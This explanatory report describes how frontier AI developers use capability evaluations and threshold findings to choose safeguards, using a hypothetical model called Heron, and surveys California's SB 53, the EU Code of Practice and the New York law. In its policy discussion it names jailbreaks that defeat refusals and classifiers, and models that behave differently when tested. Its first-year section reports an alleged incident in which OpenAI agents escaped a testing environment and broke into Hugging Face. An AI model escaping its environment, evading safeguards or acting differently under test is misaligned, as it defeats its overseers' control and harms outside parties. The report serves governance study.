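# How catastrophic-risk assessments determine the safeguards on frontier AI models

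## From test result to safeguard: the steps and the terms

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone kill many people or cripple critical infrastructure. Each company uses the results to decide what to train the model to refuse, who may use it, how closely to monitor that use, and how well to guard the model against theft. These protections are called safeguards (usually "mitigations" in laws), the tests are called capability evaluations, and a company that trains models at the largest scale is called a frontier developer. Most of these companies now publish a document, called a frontier AI framework, describing how they use test results to choose safeguards.

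Developers all follow much the same steps. The developer describes a threat scenario, sets a capability threshold, runs capability evaluations against it and reaches a finding. The finding determines which safeguards the framework requires. The developer then tests those safeguards, judges how much risk remains, decides whether to deploy, and publishes an account. Suppose a company has just trained Heron, a model with extensive knowledge of biology, and worries that it might help a novice make a biological weapon. Heron and its numbers are invented.

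The procedure rests on an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has a given dangerous ability, the developer will have specified safeguards in place. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison last updated in December 2025. That autumn the UK government listed the same practice as "responsible capability scaling" in its guidance to AI companies. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to set risk thresholds in advance and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count twelve companies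 that published or updated frameworks during 2025. *Common Elements* finds deployment safeguards in all twelve companies' frameworks, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

### Setting the threshold

A threat scenario describes how the harm would come about, in enough detail to show where a model could help. In Heron's case, someone with an undergraduate science degree and no laboratory training wants to produce and release a known pathogen. Much of the written knowledge is already online, but this person lacks the practical knowledge to tell why an experiment has failed, which Heron might supply.

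The capability threshold sets how much help a model can give before it needs safeguards. Frontier developers word the threshold for biology in nearly the same way. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI companies, compares six members' frameworks and finds slight variations on one question: does the model significantly help people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources? This extra help is called uplift. The companies have no agreed meaning for "significantly", so each uses its own judgement. Unlike most, Heron's developer sets a numerical threshold, which Heron crosses if it raises a novice's chance of completing the laboratory work by 25 percentage points over internet search alone.

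That is still a statement about ability. A risk threshold would instead limit the expected harm, usually as a probability joined to a severity: no more than one chance in 100,000 per year, say, that Heron contributes to an attack with over fifty deaths. Aviation regulators set limits of this kind, on catastrophic failures per flight hour. They have long records and well-understood failure modes to work from, though, and nobody has the equivalent for AI-assisted bioterrorism. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this difficulty of estimation as the reason most frameworks settle for capability thresholds. (It also describes compute thresholds, which count the computation used in training and work at best as a first filter for which models to examine.)

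A capability threshold leaves out most of what turns ability into danger. Heron's developer cannot learn from the 25 points how many people would attempt an attack, or whether they could get the equipment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that a company use a risk threshold to help set its capability threshold. Heron's developer would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out how much uplift would push the risk above that level. To do so, it would need the missing estimates of attempted attacks and access to equipment.

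### Compared with what?

Uplift is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result. Absolute risk is the total danger of an attack when the model is available. Marginal risk is the part of that danger the model adds beyond what already exists, including competitors' models.

Suppose 30 novices in 100 can finish the laboratory work with a search engine. Over two years, five companies release one model each, and each model raises the success rate by 5 points over the last. Every company can truthfully report a marginal increase of 5 points, far below Heron's threshold. But the success rate has risen from 30 to 55 in 100, so the fifth model's increase over the original search engine is 25 points, which is exactly the threshold.

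Companies have chosen different baselines. As of May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with the research and tools publicly available at the time. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a fixed year keeps the baseline from shifting but may be too rigid as the surrounding risk changes, and it leaves open which baseline is right.

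Some companies also use marginal risk to say how much risk they will accept at release. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding Heron protects nobody if anyone can download a rival's model that gives the same help. But the argument fails over a long series of releases, since every developer in the series can make it. Bengio and colleagues raise the same worry about models whose weights are public, warning that small marginal increases can add up to a substantial rise in overall risk.

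### Why the finding is so often "not ruled out"

The most direct capability evaluation is an uplift study. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the design, in which novices attempt a simulation of the key steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators compare success rates. Heron's developer recruits forty volunteers and asks them to culture a harmless bacterium. All forty can search the internet, and twenty also have a version of Heron without refusal training, because the evaluators are testing what the model can do, even if it would normally refuse.

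Six of the twenty searchers and nine of the twenty Heron users finish the task, a difference of 15 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly minus 15 to plus 45. Heron may be useless to a novice, or it may be well over the 25-point threshold. The developer cannot report that Heron is "below" or "above" the threshold, so it reports that it has not ruled the threshold out.

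A larger study would narrow the interval, but some uncertainty would remain however many volunteers took part. Running the real task could break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers use harmless substitutes, and nobody knows exactly how well success with a harmless bacterium predicts success with a dangerous one. A poorly designed test may also underestimate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that outside groups later found greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release testing had, by giving the models better supporting software. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to behave differently when tested.

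Written biology tests are easy to run, but they are no longer reassuring. When a model failed them, a developer could infer that it would not be much use in a laboratory. Leading models now match or beat experts on many such tests. In one study, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. A high score doesn't prove that a novice could build anything with the model's help, but it means developers can't use the test to rule that out. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to weigh several kinds of evidence together, but says the right combination remains unclear.

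In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, under stronger safeguards even though neither company had definitive evidence that its models had reached the relevant threshold. Outside the United States, Shanghai AI Lab reported similar uncertainty in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested a range of models and was "unable to rule out" that most of them fell in its yellow zone, the cautionary band, for biological and chemical risk.

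The usual response is precautionary activation, in which the developer applies the threshold's safeguards without having established that the model has crossed it. Heron's developer does this. The burden of uncertainty then falls on the company and its legitimate users, who will get more refusals, rather than on potential victims. Once the safeguards are on, however, the developer has less reason to pay for the study that would settle whether the model has crossed the threshold.

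### The safeguards and the threats they answer

The safeguards differ mainly in which attacker they stop. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) and Bengio and colleagues describe most of the kinds below. The last kind, weight security, protects the file of learned numbers that makes up the model.

| Safeguard | How it works | Threat it answers | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
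| Removing knowledge | The developer filters hazardous material out of the training data, or trains the ability away later | Anyone who obtains the model by any route | Useful science goes too, and further training or a document pasted into the prompt can restore what is missing |
| Model behaviour | Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests | A user who simply asks | Jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round the refusal |
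| Input and output classifiers | Separate programs read requests and answers and block dangerous ones | A user whose jailbreak works on the model | They need extra computing power, and some attacks pass them as well |
| Access limits | Identity checks, tiers of access, release to a few users first | Unknown users with bad intentions | They can shut out legitimate users |
| Monitoring | Software and staff review use over time and close accounts | An attacker who keeps trying, or splits a task into innocent-looking pieces | Some misuse is hard to recognise |
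| Weight security | The company restricts and defends access to the weights | A thief who would run a copy with no outside safeguards | What stops a criminal may not stop a state |

Heron's framework calls for refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and weight security. If the novice asks outright, the model refuses. If he copies a jailbreak from a forum, the classifier should catch the answer before it reaches him, and if he spends a week rephrasing his questions, monitoring should flag the account. Access limits let verified vaccine researchers use a version with looser classifiers. The other safeguards depend on weight security, because a thief with the weights can run Heron without its classifiers or monitoring and can train away the refusals. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up the same safeguards.

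Layering safeguards in this way is called defence in depth. It helps most when the layers fail for different reasons. If one prompt can defeat both the refusal training and the classifier, a developer that counts them as independent layers will overestimate its protection.

### From tested safeguards to a decision

The second round of testing therefore covers the model together with its safeguards, which the first round left out. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes that a developer start by writing down what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. The developer then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular retests, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify that conclusion. Retests are needed because new jailbreaks keep appearing. In one crowd-sourced exercise that Bengio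 and colleagues cite, participants produced over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

Heron's requirement is that a user without biology training must not be able to get sustained help with the laboratory work. The developer hires a red team, people paid to attack the system, and gives them ten test questions. Testing the classifier alone shows that it misses questions in less common languages. When everything is tested together, one prompt gets past both the refusals and the classifier, and seven of the ten questions are answered. After repairs, the best attack gets two answered and takes a professional sixty hours.

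The residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The developer argues that two answers in ten are not enough for a novice to succeed, that few novices could find the attack, and that they would have lost their accounts if they had tried for sixty hours. An opponent could reply that the professional needs to find the attack only once and post it online. A structured argument like the developer's, together with its evidence, is called a safety case.

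The capability threshold that starts this process doesn't measure how well safeguards work, because refusals, classifiers and locked-down weights leave the model's underlying capability unchanged. Yet the Seoul signatories promised to proceed only if residual risks stay below their thresholds. To check that promise, a developer has to convert a test result such as "two answers in ten, after sixty hours" into an amount of risk and compare it with a limit, but frameworks typically set no numerical limit on risk. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* attempts the conversion in an example safety case. Elsewhere, the conversion depends on the judgement of whoever in the company has authority over the release. As of February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, there was no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

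Heron's executives approve the launch, and the company publishes a system card, an account of the model's tests and safeguards. The card can also serve as the transparency report that California's SB 53 requires. Outsiders can then compare the decision with the company's framework if the framework is specific enough, but often it isn't. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve frameworks, finds the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company will do or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. Heron's 25-point threshold would at least let readers of the card see that the study was inconclusive. If the framework had said only "significantly", the company could have reported the same nine successes out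 of twenty as a finding of "below".

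## California's SB 53 and what developers must publish about safeguards

American developers published their first frameworks and system cards voluntarily. California made part of that practice compulsory with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The Act requires companies to publish how they choose safeguards but leaves the choice to them.

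The Act applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must address catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight.

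A model that helps a human hacker therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although earlier drafts of the bill covered such help. The definition also excludes information that anyone could get in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). Under this exclusion, Heron's developer may discount information that a search engine would have found, but it can't discount an answer merely because a rival's chatbot gives it too. Companies had chosen different baselines for such comparisons, and the legislature settled the question on this narrow point.

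### What the framework has to describe

The publication duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Subdivision (a) lists ten subjects for a large developer's framework, including cybersecurity, internal governance and the use of outside assessors. Three of the ten trace the path from a test result to a safeguard. The developer must describe how it approaches:

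- defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, under paragraph (2);
- applying mitigations "based on the results of assessments" against those thresholds, under paragraph (3);
- reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, under paragraph (4).

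The section contains no threshold of its own, names no safeguard, and sets no level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. Suppose Heron's framework said that the company regards 25 points of uplift as dangerous and responds to it with refusal training alone. That would appear to satisfy paragraphs (2) and (3), even if every biosecurity expert thought refusal training inadequate. Paragraph (4) requires the company to explain how it reviews its mitigations before a release, but the company decides how good they must be.

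SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so each company in effect writes a rule that the state can then enforce. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex concerns this duty. Once Heron's developer has promised classifiers for any model that it can't show to be below 25 points, it violates state law if it releases such a model without them.

This gives companies a reason to promise little, because "we will apply appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break, unlike a specific promise such as "we will apply classifiers above 25 points." A company can also change its promise. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The section doesn't prohibit Heron's developer from raising the threshold from 25 points to 35 after seeing a bad result, but the developer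 would have to defend the change publicly in writing.

### What has to come out at each release

When a frontier developer of any size deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must give the developer's website, a means of contact, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Under subdivision (c)(2), large developers, those above the revenue threshold, must also summarize (A) the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, (B) the results, (C) how far third-party evaluators were involved, and (D) "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework".

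The list covers safeguards only under (D), as steps that the framework required. Heron's system card would have to summarise the uplift study and its inconclusive result. It would also have to mention the classifiers, because Heron's framework calls for them. If the developer had added identity checks on its own initiative, it could leave them out. It isn't clear where the red team's findings belong. If the framework treats tests of safeguards as part of assessing catastrophic risk, then the two answers in ten and the sixty hours are results, and the developer must summarise them. If it doesn't, a sentence saying that the developer tested its safeguards might be enough.

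SB 53 does not require a developer to connect a safeguard to the finding that prompted it, or to explain why it went ahead with the release. A careful reader can sometimes work out the connection by comparing the framework with the system card, but only if both are specific, and frameworks often aren't.

### How the requirement to connect them fell away

For part of the summer of 2025, the bill required companies to report the connection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 16 July. Its staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), sets out the 8 July text and the amendments that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to make.

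The 8 July text didn't mention thresholds. Committee staff considered this a serious omission because companies were already using them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had reported that its o3 and o4-mini models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Staff reasoned that if companies published their thresholds, outside experts could test models against them and check the companies' reports. The amendments therefore required a developer to state in advance what it would do if a model reached each threshold, and to disclose at release whether the model had reached one and "any actions taken as a result".

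| Subject | Bill as of 8 July 2025 | Committee's amendments, 16 July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail in the framework | "Specific detail" | "Specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Thresholds | Not mentioned | The thresholds, how the developer tests for them, and what it will do at each | How the developer approaches thresholds, and mitigations based on the results |
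| Safeguards in the release report | Steps taken against identified risks, and results of tests of the mitigations | The same, plus whether the model reached a threshold and what the developer did about it | "Other steps taken" under the framework, in summary |
| Reasons for releasing the model | Required if the release would pose a catastrophic risk | Required for every release | Not required |
| First time a model reaches a threshold | No report | Report to the Attorney General within 15 days | No report |
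| Independent audit | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Largest penalty | Left blank | $10 million, for a repeated, knowing and dangerous violation | $1 million |

On safeguards, the enacted law requires less than the bill did before the committee amended it. The Act omits the 8 July text's requirement that developers publish the steps they had taken against each identified risk and the results of testing those steps. It also omits the requirement that a company releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk explain why and how it made that decision and disclose the limitations of its assessments.

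Developers have an incentive to write vague frameworks, and the audits dropped from the bill would have helped expose vague language. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol (the bill's earlier name for the framework) and identified any passage too unclear to assess compliance. The auditor would probably have flagged a promise of "appropriate safeguards". The developer would have kept the full report, and the Attorney General would have received a high-level summary.

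The committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis, from 11 September, says legislators made these cuts to meet objections from the bill's opponents. It lists the dropped audits, the smaller penalty and the newly confidential internal assessments. It does not mention the disclosures about safeguards, unless "simplifying disclosure requirements" covers them. Legislators also added an explicit penalty for failure to comply. The main duty in both July texts was to write, implement and publish the protocol, without the words "comply with".

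### What the public does not see

A developer may redact parts of its framework or transparency report to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The chapter gives no agency an express right to see that version. SB 1047, Wiener's more demanding 2024 bill, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies.

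A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Instead, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates to the Office. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, and the Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. If Heron's developer spent six months using an unreleased successor to write its software, the public could read in the framework how the company approaches such risks in general, but not what it had found.

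Because developers disclose so much only in summary or in confidence, the state depends partly on insiders to report problems. The Act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The July drafts would also have protected contractors.

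### False statements and fines

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it has followed its framework. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose Heron's developer had announced that the model was below the threshold. Its executives might sincerely have believed this, but their study of forty people was compatible with an uplift of 45 points, so they would have struggled to show that the statement was reasonable. The exception would probably cover a claim that was based on a good study and later turned out to be wrong.

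Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or comply with its own framework, or for making a forbidden statement. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that published no report would face no fine under it.

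### Why disclosure, and whether it is enough

California had already tried to prescribe safeguards through SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt reasonable safeguards, undergo audits, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and wasn't based on an empirical study of where the technology was going. He then set up a working group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group published the following June, based its principles on the motto "trust but verify". Companies would design and disclose their own safety practices,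 and others would check them.

The argument for requiring disclosure is that it is useful whether a legislature acts early or waits, since it produces the evidence that a later, stricter law would need. Acting early may lock in safeguards that don't work, while waiting may let the harm happen first. The recent history of testing supports the worry about acting early. A law passed in 2023 might well have relied on written biology tests, which have since become much less informative.

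The working group also argued that companies that publish verified safety measures will compete to have better ones, because everyone can see who has fallen behind. It cited the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking caused cancer. Requiring a company to publish its risk assessments will make that sort of concealment harder.

Some industry groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed even SB 53's limited requirements, while Anthropic supported the bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the Act as too weak. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the Act has no provisions for emergency response. If disclosures revealed an imminent catastrophe, officials might be unable to act, because SB 53 provides neither a response plan nor the legal authority to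 carry one out.

The working group itself gave a different reason to think disclosure is not enough. Developers can only disclose what they know, and they don't know enough about the risks of such a new technology. The group therefore called third-party assessment essential. The committee's July analysis compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. By these standards, the Act relies much more on trust than on verification. A company must describe its approach to using third parties and say how far they were involved in each assessment, but it could apparently meet both requirements by saying that it used none.

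### The first year

There is little public evidence on how the Act has worked, partly because it does not require the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General to produce yearly anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblowers until 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology has until the same date to recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

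The most substantial outside study so far comes from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the Act a critical first step that shouldn't be the last. They observe that risks that were hypothetical when it passed have since been documented, with models exploiting unknown software vulnerabilities and getting into outside databases. They think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a way to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over building its successors. They also say that how much detail frameworks should contain is an open question the state must settle early. Two of the writers have ties to the subject. Cuéllar co-led the working group that proposed the approach and has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency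 Services.

New York and Illinois have followed California with similar frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. The spread to other states shows that legislators find this kind of law acceptable, but it is weaker evidence that the law changes which safeguards companies apply.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, in the state's biggest legal action over AI safeguards that year. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes rather than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but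 deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments, and that it missed signs of the escape for weeks while assuring the public that it had such testing under strict control. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

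These are allegations, but they concern the period before a model's release, when SB 53 makes the least information public. The Act requires no transparency report until release, and the summaries of internal risk are confidential. Its penalty clause provides only for fines, so Bonta couldn't have used it to get the orders he is asking for. He was free to use other laws because the Act's duties add to those in existing law.

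It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the attack under the Act. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without such harm, the incident must involve either harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the July drafts, a loss of control that damaged property would have been enough.

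### What may change

In 2026 California began to build the system of auditors that SB 53 lacks, when Governor Newsom signed two bills (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. In an executive order that September, Newsom told state agencies to speed up their work on both laws and convened four experts (Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich) to advise on updating the state's AI safety laws.

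The recommendations, which Newsom announced on 18 November, would move California back towards prescriptive rules. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and require developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This goes well beyond the audits that legislators removed in 2025, which would have begun only in 2030 and checked companies against their own promises.

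Auditors who depend on developers for work may go easy on them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes METR staff member Rif Saurous telling a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The experts suggest that the state revoke the licences of auditors who lose their independence, and consider assigning evaluations itself so that companies no longer choose their evaluators. They also recommend cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and making companies disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development. Under their proposals, the state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement.

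The proposed emergency power answers the objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and to lift the order once the danger had passed. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate beforehand that they could shut their models down, whereas the committee's July 2025 amendments had only required them to disclose whether they could.

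None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

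## The EU Code of Practice and the New York and Illinois laws

Under SB 53 a company can release a model without explaining why it thought its safeguards were good enough. In Europe, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to give a regulator that explanation, and to hold a model back if they can't justify releasing it. New York and Illinois have mostly followed California, although Illinois has added the independent audits that California's legislators dropped.

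The Safety and Security chapter of the July 2025 Code covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable models. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

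### From risk tier to safeguard

Every signatory must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, the company defines risk tiers, which serve as capability thresholds. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable, be defined by what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. If Heron had reached the top tier in its framework, the developer would have to add a higher one.

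Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe, at a high level, which mitigations the company would need once a model reaches each tier. Heron's framework, which commits Heron to using classifiers above 25 points of uplift, would easily meet this requirement. A framework that specified "appropriate safeguards" at every tier would be hard to reconcile with it, though "high-level" could allow a thin description. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, which should give it some warning that it will need stronger safeguards.

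The Code sets no limit on risk. Each company writes its own acceptance criteria, the rules by which it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and must justify them. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, thinks the main protection is that companies must set these criteria beforehand, so they can't adjust their tolerance to suit a release. But a company may update its framework, so Heron's developer could still try to raise its tier from 25 points to 35 after a bad result. It would have to record how and why in a changelog, justify the new criteria, and show the updated framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, within five business days of confirming it.

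Measure 4.1 also requires the company to include a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model, the model improves later, or someone gets around the safeguards. Heron's measured uplift was 15 points, below the tier, but the study's results were compatible with an uplift of 45. A developer that took the margin seriously would treat the tier as reached. The Code therefore comes close to requiring precautionary activation, although it doesn't set the size of the margin.

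Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations, and repeat the assessment.

The company chooses the mitigations, but Measure 5.1 requires them to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or further training that removes refusals. The measure's examples include filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and giving vetted users access first. Refusal training alone seemed to be enough for SB 53, which sets no standard for the quality of a safeguard. Under the Code, Heron's developer would struggle to defend using only refusal training if a jailbreak copied from a forum could defeat it.

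Measure 6.1 requires the company to name the attackers it intends to keep from stealing the model's weights. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. The company must judge for itself whether to expect state attackers. Commitment 6 exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

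### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

The company sets out its reasoning in a Safety and Security Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe how it decided to proceed, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.3 requires the report to include every test result relevant to the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. The company must also describe each safety mitigation, how it meets Measure 5.1, and its limitations.

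Under the EU Code, the sixty-hour attack plainly belongs in the report from Heron's developer, although it was unclear whether the developer had to disclose the red team's findings in California. The developer's argument assumed that few novices could find the attack, so the report should list the attack's appearance on a public forum as a condition that would undermine the argument. If someone posted the attack, Measure 7.6 would require the developer to update the report. Even without such an event, a company must generally update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

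The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. A company acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The Code does not require the company to wait for a reply, so officials may start reading about Heron's safeguards when the public is already using the model.

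The public gets much less. Measure 10.2 calls for companies to publish summaries of the framework and the model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and companies may remove material that is commercially sensitive or would weaken a safeguard. The summary of a model report must include high-level descriptions of the results and the mitigations, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to include the reasons for release.

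A company that used no independent evaluators must show the AI Office that it met the Code's conditions for going without them. After release, Measure 3.5 generally requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Researchers could then repeat Heron's uplift study with a larger group of volunteers.

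### A voluntary code under a binding law

No company has to sign the Code, and Meta refused to, according to the overview *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Article 55 of the AI Act is binding and requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but it gives little detail on how. According to the Code's stated objectives, reproduced in the unofficial online edition *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), the Code is a guide for demonstrating compliance with the Act, but following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A company could follow every measure in the Code and still break the law, and one that refused to sign could comply in some other way.

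Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duty. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to mitigate a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. It isn't clear whether the Commission has used any of these powers to challenge a developer's choice of safeguards.

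A detailed model report is a weak check if the officials who receive it lack the time or expertise to find flaws in its argument. The experts who led the drafting of the Code praised the AI Office's staff but thought there were far too few of them. They supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people, and said that constant deadlines left nobody free to follow frontier AI developments.

### What New York's amendments removed

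New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law than California's. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the original bill's two main provisions required developers to publish a safety protocol and to implement "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed over 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general could sue over violations of either. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A New York court could have found Heron's safeguards inadequate even if the developer had done everything its own framework promised.

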